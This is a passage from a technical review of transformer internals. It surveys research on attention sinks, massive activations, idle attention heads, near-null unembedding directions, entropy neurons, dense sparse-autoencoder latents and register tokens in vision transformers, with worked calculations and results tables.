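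In longer texts, the sink needs a larger lead in score to keep the same share of attention. With 9,999 other tokens at −4 instead of 999, its share would fall from 75% to 23%. To get half of the attention in a text of 4,096 tokens, a sink has to score about 8.3 above the other tokens if they all score the same. Xiao and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, the last token of a text of this length often gave the first token more than half of its attention in every layer except the lowest two.

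In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues saw this pattern begin in layer 3, directly after the massive activations appear. Scores between ordinary tokens were often negative, while scores with the spike tokens were slightly positive. This is possible because the spike tokens' keys are nearly constant. After normalization, a spike token's vector has only two sizeable entries, which are about 55 and −32.5 in LLaMA2-7B before the learned weights. Multiplying this vector by the key matrix gives roughly

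$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx 55\,w_a - 32.5\,w_b$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of the key matrix for the two spike dimensions, with the normalization weights included. The result is the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the keys of spike tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space.

A constant key becomes a sink only if most queries point towards it. One can split each query into a part $c$ that all tokens share and a part $r$ that differs between them:

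$$q\cdot k_{\text{sink}} = c\cdot k_{\text{sink}} + r\cdot k_{\text{sink}}$$

If $c$ points in the direction of $k_{\text{sink}}$, the first term raises the sink's score for every token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of two heads, one with a sink and one without. In the head with a sink, the queries lay closer to the sink's key than to ordinary keys. In the other head, they lay about equally far from both. The plots illustrate the idea but don't prove it, because reducing many dimensions to two can distort distances.

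The team also trained 7-billion-parameter models with different numbers of dimensions per head. The sink ratio, which reflects how often attention to a token exceeds a threshold, rose from 4.1% with 8 dimensions per head to 46.0% with 128. This fits the idea that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the others. But perplexity also improved, from 11.3 to 10.1. In the team's other runs, a poorly chosen learning rate lowered the sink ratio, so better-trained models may simply have more sinks.

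GPT-2 adds a learned constant, or bias, to every query, which makes part of what the queries share explicit. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink to an interaction between this query bias, the first feed-forward block's effect on the position vector, and the structure of the key matrix. Yet models that lack any one of the three still develop sinks. Sinks can therefore form differently in different models, and an explanation for one model may not hold for another.

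The first token seems to become a sink because every other token can attend to it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained two-layer networks with attention but no positional information, on sequences in which position did not matter. When each token could attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the first token became a sink. When every token could attend to a group of opening tokens, all the tokens in that group became sinks.

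### The same vector for every token

A head's output at token $k$ is a weighted average of value vectors, which one can split into the part from the sinks and the part from all other tokens:

$$o_k = \sum_{i\in C} p_i^k v_i + \sum_{i\notin C} p_i^k v_i$$

Here $C$ is the set of sinks, $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$, and $p_i^k$ is the weight that token $k$ gives it. Sun, Chen and colleagues computed both sums in LLaMA2-7B for the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where the sinks are "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was nearly the same vector at every token. They repeated this for four other short texts in layers 3, 15 and 30, and within each layer the vectors looked alike across tokens and texts. They conclude that the sinks add a constant to the attention output, like a bias.

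These results come from visual comparisons of a few sentences. Su and colleagues' survey describes a more systematic measurement from a study called KVSink. For each head, KVSink calculated the average cosine similarity between the sinks' contributions to different tokens, and found it to be high in every head with a sink.

However, cosine similarity compares only directions. If a head has a single sink, the sink's contribution at token $k$ is $p^k v_{\text{sink}}$, so the cosine between its contributions at any two tokens is exactly 1, whatever the attention weights. For example, the contribution is 4.5 times as long at a token with 90% of its attention on the sink as at a token with 20%. The measurement therefore shows that the contribution's direction is constant, but not whether its length is constant too.

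An and colleagues found that the attention weight on LLaMA2-7B's spike tokens ranged from 20% to 95%. The more weight the sink receives, the less the other tokens contribute. Researchers explaining why models learn sinks mostly focus on this reduction rather than on the constant vector.

### Heads that do nothing

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) propose in *Quantizable Transformers* that a sink lets a head leave the residual stream almost unchanged. When the pattern a head responds to is absent, the head has nothing useful to add, and placing its attention weight on a token with a small value vector keeps it from adding noise.

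"Quantizable Transformers: Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing" examines BERT-base after fine-tuning on natural language inference. In the last layers, over 97% of the outlier values occurred at separators, periods and commas. One head put almost all of its attention on these tokens, whose value vectors were small, so it added almost nothing to the residual stream. At other times it put some of its attention on other tokens and updated the residual stream selectively. A vision transformer showed a similar pattern on uninformative background patches.

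The account also offers a reason for the outliers. Softmax can never give a token a weight of exactly zero, because that would require an infinite difference between scores. Training can therefore always reduce the leftover noise a little by increasing the difference, and the activations behind the scores keep growing. If this is right, a model that can produce exact zeros should not need large activations. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this by stretching the softmax output slightly and cutting it off at zero and one:

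$$p_i' = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,p_i + \gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, every attention weight below about 2.9% becomes zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each of them 0.8%, so all its weights become zero and the head outputs zero without needing a sink.

In BERT-base, this lowered the largest activation from 735 to about 20 and slightly improved perplexity, from 4.49 to 4.41. Stretching only the upper end, which allows weights of exactly one but not zero, left the largest activation at about 740. So the benefit comes specifically from letting the model ignore tokens, as the account predicts. The method worked less well in a small version of OPT, a model that predicts the next token. The largest activation fell from 340 to 63, but perplexity rose from 15.84 to 16.29, and the team could not explain why.

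*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reproduced such idle heads in a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each sequence starts with a special token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character instead copies the one before the trigger.

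They trained a model with one attention head and one feed-forward block on this task. At trigger characters, the head attended to the preceding character. At all other characters it was dormant, attending mostly to the special first token, which had the smallest value vector. Disabling the head ruined the copying but left the ordinary predictions intact.

The sink kept growing after the model had learned the task. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model, in which the scores for the next character after an ordinary character $v$ are

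$$\log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta + \frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+M}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,e_k$$

The first term comes from the feed-forward block and is already correct. In the second, $\alpha$ is the sink's attention score and $\beta$ its value vector. The third term is noise from the other $M$ tokens. Character $k$ occurs $M_k$ times among them, and each occurrence raises the score of that character by an amount that depends on $\xi_k$. (The vector $e_k$ has a 1 for character $k$ and zeros elsewhere.)

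Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the noise roughly in proportion to $e^{-\alpha}$. The extra loss from small noise is proportional to its square, so the pressure to raise $\alpha$ further is proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + \text{constant}$$

The sink's score therefore grows indefinitely, but more and more slowly. The trained model was nearly perfect at both parts of the task after 1,000 steps, but the score continued to rise for much longer, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

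The sink's value vector shrinks for a related reason. As the sink receives more attention, its value vector affects the output more, so training removes whatever in the vector favours one character over another. As the vector shrinks, attending to the sink disturbs the output less. When Guo's team replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, the model learned the task without a sink.

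The derivation does not prove that sinks are necessary, since it also allows optimal solutions in which $\alpha$ is small and $\beta$ cancels the noise exactly. Exact cancellation works because the derivation treats the counts $M_k$ as fixed. In real texts the counts vary, so a constant value vector could not cancel the noise, and a strong sink is the more plausible solution.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, where a head in layer 16 is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Attention to the sink is therefore a sign that a head is idle, and how idle it is depends on the text. They also saw sinks and small value vectors reinforce each other during the training of OLMo-7B.

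### A key without a value

If a sink only has to absorb attention weight, it needs a key that attracts queries but no content in its value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested this by adding a learned key to each head, with a value vector fixed at zero. In models trained this way, the sink moved from the first token to the added key, and the models performed about as well as ordinary ones. Adding a learned value vector without a key left the sink on the first token. The paper concludes that a sink acts as a key bias that stores surplus attention and may contribute nothing to the values.

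This is stronger evidence about content than the small value vectors in BERT, because here the sink's value vector is exactly zero. A model can therefore learn to predict text about equally well when its sinks have no content. The small, constant vector in an ordinary model may still be useful, because a model trained with that vector may have learned to rely on it. A sink with a zero value vector also still affects the output, because its attention weight determines how much the other tokens contribute.

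### Less mixing between tokens

Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer blends information from several tokens, and after many layers the tokens might become hard to tell apart.

An attention sink can keep tokens distinct, as a small example shows. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and 3, and every layer adds their average to both. After three layers, the values are 15 and 17. They still differ by 2, but their average has grown from 2 to 16, so the difference is only an eighth of the average and the tokens look almost the same after normalization. If each token instead gives 90% of its attention weight to a sink with a value of zero, each layer adds only a tenth of the average. After three layers, the values are about 1.66 and 3.66, and the difference is still three quarters of the average.

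According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026), attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, as in the calculation, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens, which would otherwise all receive the sink's content. This is consistent with a spike token having a near-constant vector after normalization.

The paper supports this with an intervention. Suppressing the massive activations can also make the sinks disappear, but removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back without the massive activations. This suggests that attention to the first token is a problem mainly when it would spread that token's content. The result fits the no-op account equally well, because an idle head also needs a sink that adds nothing.

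The two accounts describe the same operation at different scales. The no-op account is about a single head that has nothing to add, while the mixing account is about the effect on tokens when many heads add too much over many layers. One could distinguish them by testing whether sinks become stronger in deeper models even when individual heads have just as much useful information to add.

### Nearby words and distant words

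Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that sinks help with short-range prediction. They observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens. The sink might keep thousands of distant tokens from adding up to a large share of such a head's attention. To test their proposal, they trained models in which only certain positions in the text counted towards the training loss.

| Positions that counted | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
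|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Leaving out the first thousand or so positions cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 13.0% without changing perplexity. The largest activation grew tenfold, so massive activations alone do not produce sinks. The team concludes that sinks mostly result from training on short contexts, where they help with local prediction.

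The short-range account doesn't obviously predict these numbers. A head that ignores distant tokens has the most of them to ignore late in a text, and the late positions are the ones that still counted. Another possible explanation is that the first token is the usual sink because it is the only one that all the others can attend to. If only positions from 1,024 onwards count, each of them can attend to all of the first 1,024 tokens, and any of those tokens could serve as a sink. This would resemble the experiment where a whole group of opening tokens became sinks. If the sink ratio measures only attention to the first token, it would miss sinks elsewhere. Checking where attention goes in these models would show whether this happened.

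The first three rows give the mixing account little support. A longer text gives each token more tokens to mix with, but extending the range from 1,024 to 4,096 positions did not raise the sink ratio. However, this comparison covers only one model size.

### Can a constant vector carry information?

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that sinks also carry usable information, through a mechanism they call "catch, tag, and release". The accounts above treat the sink only as a way for a head to add less to the residual stream. In Zhang and colleagues' account, several tokens attend to the same sink (catch), so the head adds the sink's value vector to each of them (tag). The tokens then continue through the network with this vector in their residual streams (release), and later layers can use it to identify those tokens.

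The sink's constant value vector is the main evidence that the sink is empty, but it is also what we should expect on this account, because a tag should be constant. If all tagged tokens receive the same vector, a later head can find them with a single query direction. Suppose that some tokens give the sink 90% of their attention and the rest give it 10%. If a later head's query has a dot product of 10 with the sink's value vector, the tag alone adds 9 to the scores of the first group and 1 to those of the second. The difference of 8 is the same as the one that gave the sink 75% of the attention among 1,000 tokens. This calculation ignores normalization and assumes that the later head's key matrix preserves the tag. The pattern of which tokens receive the sink's value vector could therefore carry a lot of information about the text, even though the vector itself carries none.

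The evidence for an empty sink mostly concerns the value vector. Line breaks can replace the first tokens, the first token cannot attend to later text, and its vector is nearly constant after normalization. These results strongly suggest that the first token stores almost nothing about the text. They don't rule out tags, because the weight on the sink can still vary from token to token.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink contributes nearly the same vector at every token, which is evidence against its serving as a tag, since a tag that every token receives equally distinguishes nothing. But they looked at a few short sentences in three layers, and a tag might involve only some heads or some kinds of text. For example, the amount that the head that is idle on Wikipedia and active on code adds from the sink could in principle indicate the kind of text to later layers. The sink's small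 value vectors would make a tag faint, but later layers might still be able to read it if little else in the residual stream points in the same direction. Models whose sinks have a value of exactly zero work without this kind of tag, but ordinary networks may still use it.

A mean ablation could test for tags in an ordinary model. It would replace the vector $p^k v_{\text{sink}}$ that the sink adds at each token with its average over many tokens, which keeps the constant and removes the differences between tokens. The contribution of all other tokens would stay unchanged. If performance fell, later layers would be using those differences, provided that the average itself did no harm. A classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the sink's contribution would give weaker evidence, because it would show that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

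The mean ablation of massive activations in LLaMA2-7B did not test this, because it fixed two values in the sink's hidden state but every token could still vary the weight it gave the sink. Tokens could also vary this weight when the first tokens were replaced with line breaks.

A second ablation would hold the sink's contribution fixed and set the total weight on the other tokens to its average, while preserving their relative weights. This would show whether a head needs to vary how much it adds, even if nothing reads a tag. There is already indirect evidence that heads need to do this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sinks nearly disappeared when each head had a gate that scaled its output based on the current hidden state, but remained common when the gate was the same for every input. A fixed gate can supply a constant reduction, so the sinks must have been doing something that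 changes with the text.

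## Directions that barely affect the output vocabulary: null-space signals and dense latents

An idle head still adds its sink's value vector to the residual stream. If that vector raised the scores of particular words, idle heads would change predictions they should leave unaffected. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that in the LLaMA2 models, the first token's state lies almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. The logit lens uses the same matrix, so it shows almost nothing there. Other researchers have since found signals that vary with the text in such directions, so a direction that the logit lens can't read may still carry information.

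### The bottom of the unembedding matrix

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns a normalized state $h$ with $d$ dimensions into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Its singular value decomposition splits this step into $d$ separate channels:

$$W_U = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad W_U h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot h)\,u_i$$

The unit vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and the unit vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular patterns of scores over the vocabulary. The singular value $\sigma_i$ determines how strongly the part of $h$ along $v_i$ changes the logits.

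GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens. Suppose a normalized state has a component of length 5 along a direction with a singular value of 50, and a component of length 25 along a direction with a singular value of 0.1. The first changes the logits by a vector of length 250, or typically about 1.1 per token. The second is five times as long but changes them by a vector of length 2.5, or about 0.011 per token, which is a hundredth of the effect. Applying the logit lens to the second direction alone still produces a list of top tokens, because some token always scores highest, but the differences between tokens are tiny.

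Strictly, a null space contains only directions with a singular value of exactly zero. Researchers use the term more loosely for the directions with the smallest values, and they set the cutoff in different places. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the singular values in GPT-2 small drop sharply to nearly zero around number 755, which leaves about a dozen directions. The values in LLaMA2-13B decline more gradually, and Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest values "dark" (256 of 5,120).

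Oddly, training leaves such directions unused by the output. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout is the cause, because it randomly sets values to zero during training and so encourages a model to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in dropout. The version trained with dropout had lower singular values, with the largest gap among the ten or so smallest.

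### Removing bands of the spectrum

Cancedda initially thought the dark directions might store long-range information about a text where it would not interfere with predicting the next word. To test this, Cancedda sorted the directions of LLaMA2-7B, 13B and 70B by singular value into 20 equal bands, removed some bands from the activations and measured the loss on 405 English web prompts. As a control, Cancedda removed random directions instead.

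Cancedda first filtered the output of one feed-forward block at a time. In LLaMA2-13B, the blocks in layers 1 and 4 mattered far more than all others. With the layer 4 block filtered, the loss stayed poor until the filter let the darkest 5% through. That block also writes the model's massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, too, the block that writes the massive activations produces the sink vector. In LLaMA2-70B, the blocks in layers 3 and 9 build the sink vector in steps.

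The vector that the layer-4 block adds to the first token is very long and almost completely dark. The last few layers replace it with a prediction for the second token. Since two dimensions hold nearly all of the vector's length, the unembedding matrix must give their combination hardly any weight. Idle heads may still add content that isn't dark to other tokens, because each head multiplies the sink's state by its own value and output matrices before adding the result.

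Filtering the whole residual stream after a given layer affects every token, so it can't show whether the damage comes from the sink or from dark content elsewhere. To separate the two, Cancedda swapped the filtered part of each state with the corresponding part from another text, at the same layer and position, instead of deleting it. The first token is the same special marker in every text, so the swap leaves its state unchanged but changes the others. Sparing the darkest band from the swap brought no sudden improvement in loss. When Cancedda instead filtered only the first token, sparing that band improved the loss sharply.

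Cancedda concludes that the dark directions mainly serve to enable attention sinks. The swap supports this for the average loss, but it gives every later token a dark component of typical size from another text. It therefore shows only that the text-specific content of this band is no more important than that of other bands, not that it has no use.

If the dark band's function is to support attention sinks, a model should still work well without other low bands as long as the darkest one stays. Cancedda removed the five bands just above the darkest, which contain 25% of the directions, from LLaMA2-13B after layer 13. The loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.3. Results were similar on code samples and in the other two models.

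Cancedda tested the effect on generated text by removing about a tenth of the directions after layer 4, using a prompt that advertised flights to see grizzly bears in Alaska. When he removed the darkest directions, the model produced strings such as "the 15, the 16, the 15". When he kept the darkest band and removed the bands above it, the model wrote a coherent paragraph about grizzly bears. Removing random directions also made the model repeat itself, though in whole sentences, so this layer is fragile in general. Cancedda suggests that without a sink, its share of attention goes to earlier tokens, and heads copy too much from them.

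A few later tokens also receive steady attention from many tokens after them. Cancedda identified these by thresholds on the mean and variance of the attention they received, which about 3% of token-layer pairs in LLaMA2-13B met. From layer 14 onwards, their states were much darker than those of ordinary tokens. But their cosine similarity with the first token's state was close to zero, so they occupy different dark directions. It is still unclear whether they are additional sinks.

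The bottom of the spectrum may also contain information about the text at ordinary tokens. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) notes that Cancedda's work did not establish what dark components do at later tokens, and examines how they relate to a model's use of context. *HARP* (2025) detects a model's false statements using the part of the state that the unembedding matrix filters out, which it calls the "reasoning subspace". The detector's success shows that this subspace contains information but does not show that the model uses it.

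### Neurons that change confidence without choosing a word

There is better evidence that models use entropy neurons. A neuron is an intermediate value in a feed-forward block and adds its own output vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

Researchers had already found neurons in GPT-2's last layer with very large output weights but almost no effect on the logits. Weight decay constantly shrinks weights during training, so a neuron that keeps large ones probably does something useful. To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues multiply each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, normalize the result and compute its variance across the vocabulary. A low variance means that the neuron changes all logits by about the same amount,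 and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The entropy neurons they selected in GPT-2 small write almost exclusively into the dozen or so near-null directions of the unembedding matrix.

These neurons affect the output through the final normalization. One can split the last state into a part $h_v$ that the unembedding matrix reads and a dark part $h_n$. With RMSNorm, and with its learned weights counted as part of $W_U$, the logits are approximately

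$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\;W_U h_v}{\sqrt{\lVert h_v\rVert^2 + \lVert h_n\rVert^2}}$$

The dark part, $h_n$, adds nothing to the numerator of each logit but increases the denominator, so when an entropy neuron lengthens $h_n$, every logit shrinks by the same factor. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0 when $h_n$ is zero. Their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If $h_n$ becomes about 1.73 times as long as $h_v$, the denominator doubles, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The tokens stay in the same order, but the prediction is less confident.

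Calculations of a component's direct contribution to the logits usually treat this normalization as fixed, so they omit the only large effect such a neuron has.

To measure how much of a neuron's effect on the loss passes through normalization, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons twice. They first set a neuron to its mean and let the final LayerNorm recompute its denominator, which gives the total effect. They then repeated the ablation with the denominator frozen at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total. Normalization accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

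Mean ablation reveals the neuron's effect here, so the neuron's variation carries information that the model uses. In LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, mean ablation of the massive activations did no harm because their values were nearly constant. The measurements do not show that entropy neurons are critical in the way massive activations are, because Stolfo's team averaged the absolute change in loss, which counts increases and decreases alike.

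When the team stopped the activation of neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small from rising above its mean, the loss fell slightly where the model was right and rose steeply where it was confidently wrong. The neuron therefore works as a hedge against confident errors. It is especially active on repeated text, which a model can often continue with near certainty. When the team repeated a sequence of 100 tokens, limiting the neuron during the repetition lowered the entropy by up to 70%.

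They also traced part of the neuron's input to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Forcing a head to attend only to the first token, the attention sink, effectively switches it off. Switching off one induction head this way substantially lowered neuron 2378's activation on repeated text, and switching off two more brought it close to its level before the repetition.

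Later studies support the mechanism but show limits to what it explains. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) ablated the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Medium and in versions of it with LayerNorm removed. In the original model, the ablation changed entropy far more than loss, as the mechanism predicts. Models without LayerNorm are overconfident, and losing the effect of these neurons does not fully explain why. With the three neurons ablated, the original model and the versions without LayerNorm had matching entropies, but their losses still differed by about 2%.

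*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar output weights, before and after models were further trained as assistants. It concludes that these neurons cannot explain why the models' confidence differs after this training. However, earlier layers might activate the same neurons more or less strongly after training, even if the output weights are similar.

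According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), ablating entropy neurons also changes whether a model answers from the supplied text or from what it learned in training, and does so more often than ablating random neurons. Multiplying all logits by the same factor can't change which token ranks first, so if the answers were the top-ranked tokens, this result suggests that entropy neurons do more than rescale the logits. The figures for Pythia and Gemma also suggest this.

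Models can also regulate confidence through readable directions. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in Pythia-410M that change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token distribution. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) locates this frequency bias in a single direction of the unembedding matrix. Cancedda reports that in LLaMA2, the direction with the largest singular value closely tracks token frequency. The logit lens can therefore reveal a way of lowering confidence that uses directions with large singular values, but it misses one that uses directions with the smallest.

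### Latents that are active on many tokens

Sparse autoencoders don't use the unembedding matrix, so they might find signals that the logit lens misses. Although their training favors sparsity, they also learn some dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. These latents are hard to describe from the texts that activate them, and some developers have tried to remove them with additional penalties.

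Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are artifacts of SAE training. They trained an SAE on the output of layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer (counting from zero). They then removed all the directions spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned virtually no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents as before. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

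Dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations, but the test does not show that the language model uses it, because the team changed only the SAE's training data. Any direction in which activations vary on most tokens would pass the test, whether or not a later block uses it.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a signal that takes both signs. If the signal is +3 on one token and −3 on another, one latent is active at 3 on the first token and its opposite is active at 3 on the second. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues score this pairing for latent $i$ as

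$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(e_i,e_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the direction that the latent reads and $d_i$ the direction that it writes. In practice the score approaches 1 only when both cosines are close to −1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, saw opposing latents in OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small. They suspect a failure of optimization, in which the less active latent cancels mistaken activations of the other. A latent can cancel another only if both are active on the same token, which should rarely happen if the two represent opposite signs of one signal. Some pairs in Gemma switch from one latent to the other when the topic changes, which fits the opposite-signs explanation, but cancellation may explain other pairs.

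### Sorting dense latents by what they track

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues then used the following automated tests to sort the dense latents of Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, into six classes.

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in magnitude |
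| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the expected direction |
| Null-space | Directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores | Over 0.2 of the reading direction's length in the last 10 singular directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share an initial |
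| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts activity with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
| PCA | PC1, the direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity with PC1 above 0.75 |

Several of these classes are simple to describe. For example, paragraph latents respond to the real start of a paragraph and ignore line breaks that the team inserted for formatting. There may be more classes. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searches frequently active latents for ones specific to a single language.

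The right description of a context-binding latent changes from text to text. An opposing pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team steered the model by adding one latent's direction while it continued a text, then had a language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge was undecided in 4.3% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 71.1% when they came from other texts. Part of this gap is expected, because any continuation resembles the text it continues. The direction in which verdicts changed is better evidence. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changed verdicts moved towards the added latent, compared with about half expected by chance. An automated description based on many texts would miss such a signal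 even if the model uses it in each of them.

### What null-space latents do

At layer 25, only about 0.4% of all latents pass the null-space test, but 75% of those are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of the layer's dense latents. They are hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them. They mostly promote tokens that rarely occurred in training, as one might expect of directions with almost no systematic effect on the vocabulary.

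The threshold of 0.2 is lenient. If it refers to a share of the vector's length, as the description of the test suggests, a latent at the threshold has only 4% of its squared length in the near-null directions. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach about 0.07. Passing the test therefore shows that a latent reads from these directions more than expected by chance, but it may still read mainly from other directions.

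To test whether the latents affect confidence, the team fixed the residual stream at a constant value along the direction of each latent above 0.3 and measured the change in prediction entropy. Some latents changed entropy far more than 50 randomly chosen ones did, and latent 14325 had the largest effect. The effect shrank considerably when the team repeated the ablation with the RMSNorm scale frozen. The activations of latent 14325 and its opposite, 13748, also correlate strongly with entropy. This pair seems to track the same kind of signal that entropy neurons write.

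Other null-space latents barely changed the entropy. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues speculate that some may track the attention sink, since the first token's state also lies in near-null directions, but they did not test this. A test could ablate such a latent at the first token and measure attention in later layers. It would need an SAE from earlier in the network, because no layers follow layer 25.

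### A latent for the first token

OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small contain a latent for the first token. Gao and colleagues examined the most active latents in several layer 8 SAEs trained with different settings, and repeatedly found the same ones. The two densest track position. One grows more active towards the end of the text, and the other towards the beginning, except at the first token. The third densest is active on about 30% of tokens. Its value is usually between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first token and much smaller at all others. They rescaled every vector to the same length before training, so this narrow range means that the direction of the first token's state hardly varies between texts.

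The large value has an obvious description, but most of the latent's activations do not. The texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens make up about 1.6% of all tokens, and they account for only about one in twenty of the latent's activations. Gao and colleagues could find no pattern in the rest. They suggest that these small values are interference from other signals that happen to point partly along the first-token direction. The latent would therefore seem perfectly interpretable to a researcher who looked only at its strongest activations, but meaningless to one who sampled them all at random.

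### More than half remain unexplained

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues report that they have explained less than half of all dense latents, but give no exact share. Even this may overstate how many have a known function, because the null-space and PCA classes describe only the direction in which a latent points. For example, the latents aligned with PC1 usually come as an opposing pair and reappear in SAEs of different sizes and sparsity, but they have no obvious interpretation.

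Some of the unexplained latents may be noisy mixtures of many rarely active signals. Others may be mixtures of dense signals that would be easy to describe separately. Suppose a model represents position $p$ in one direction and confidence $c$ in another, and both matter at every token. Training for sparsity does little to separate them, since both would be active anyway. The SAE could learn one latent for $p + c$ and another for $p - c$ and reconstruct the activations equally well, but each latent would look meaningless on its own. Recovering the two signals would require analysing the subspace that the dense latents span together, instead of describing the latents one at a time.

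## Models given an explicit substitute: registers, attention biases and gates

Ablating a part shows whether a trained model depends on it, but not whether the model had to develop it. Researchers have tested the second question by giving models a substitute, such as extra tokens, extra keys and values, or gates that can reduce the output of attention heads. If massive activations and sinks then disappear and performance doesn't drop, models don't need them in that form, and the substitutes that work suggest what the originals were for.

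### Background patches with unusually long vectors

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a token. Most versions add a class token, which starts out the same for every image and collects information about the whole image. Every token can attend to every other, so no patch has the privileged position that the first token has in a language model.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that these models nevertheless develop a few tokens with very long vectors. They mainly studied DINOv2, a family of vision models trained on unlabelled images. In the largest model, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100 at the output, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Most lay in uniform background areas, on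 patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

The threshold of 150 was chosen by hand, but the lengths formed two separate groups, so the exact value matters little. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers. That rule finds outliers in every model, even one whose lengths form a single group.

Darcet's team then used linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a token's vector. The high-norm tokens had lost much of their local information. Probes identified a patch's position in the image with 41.7% accuracy from ordinary tokens but 22.8% from high-norm ones, and they also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. However, the high-norm tokens held more information about the whole image than ordinary ones did. The table gives the accuracy of probes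 that classified an image from a single token.

| Classification task | Class token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|---|
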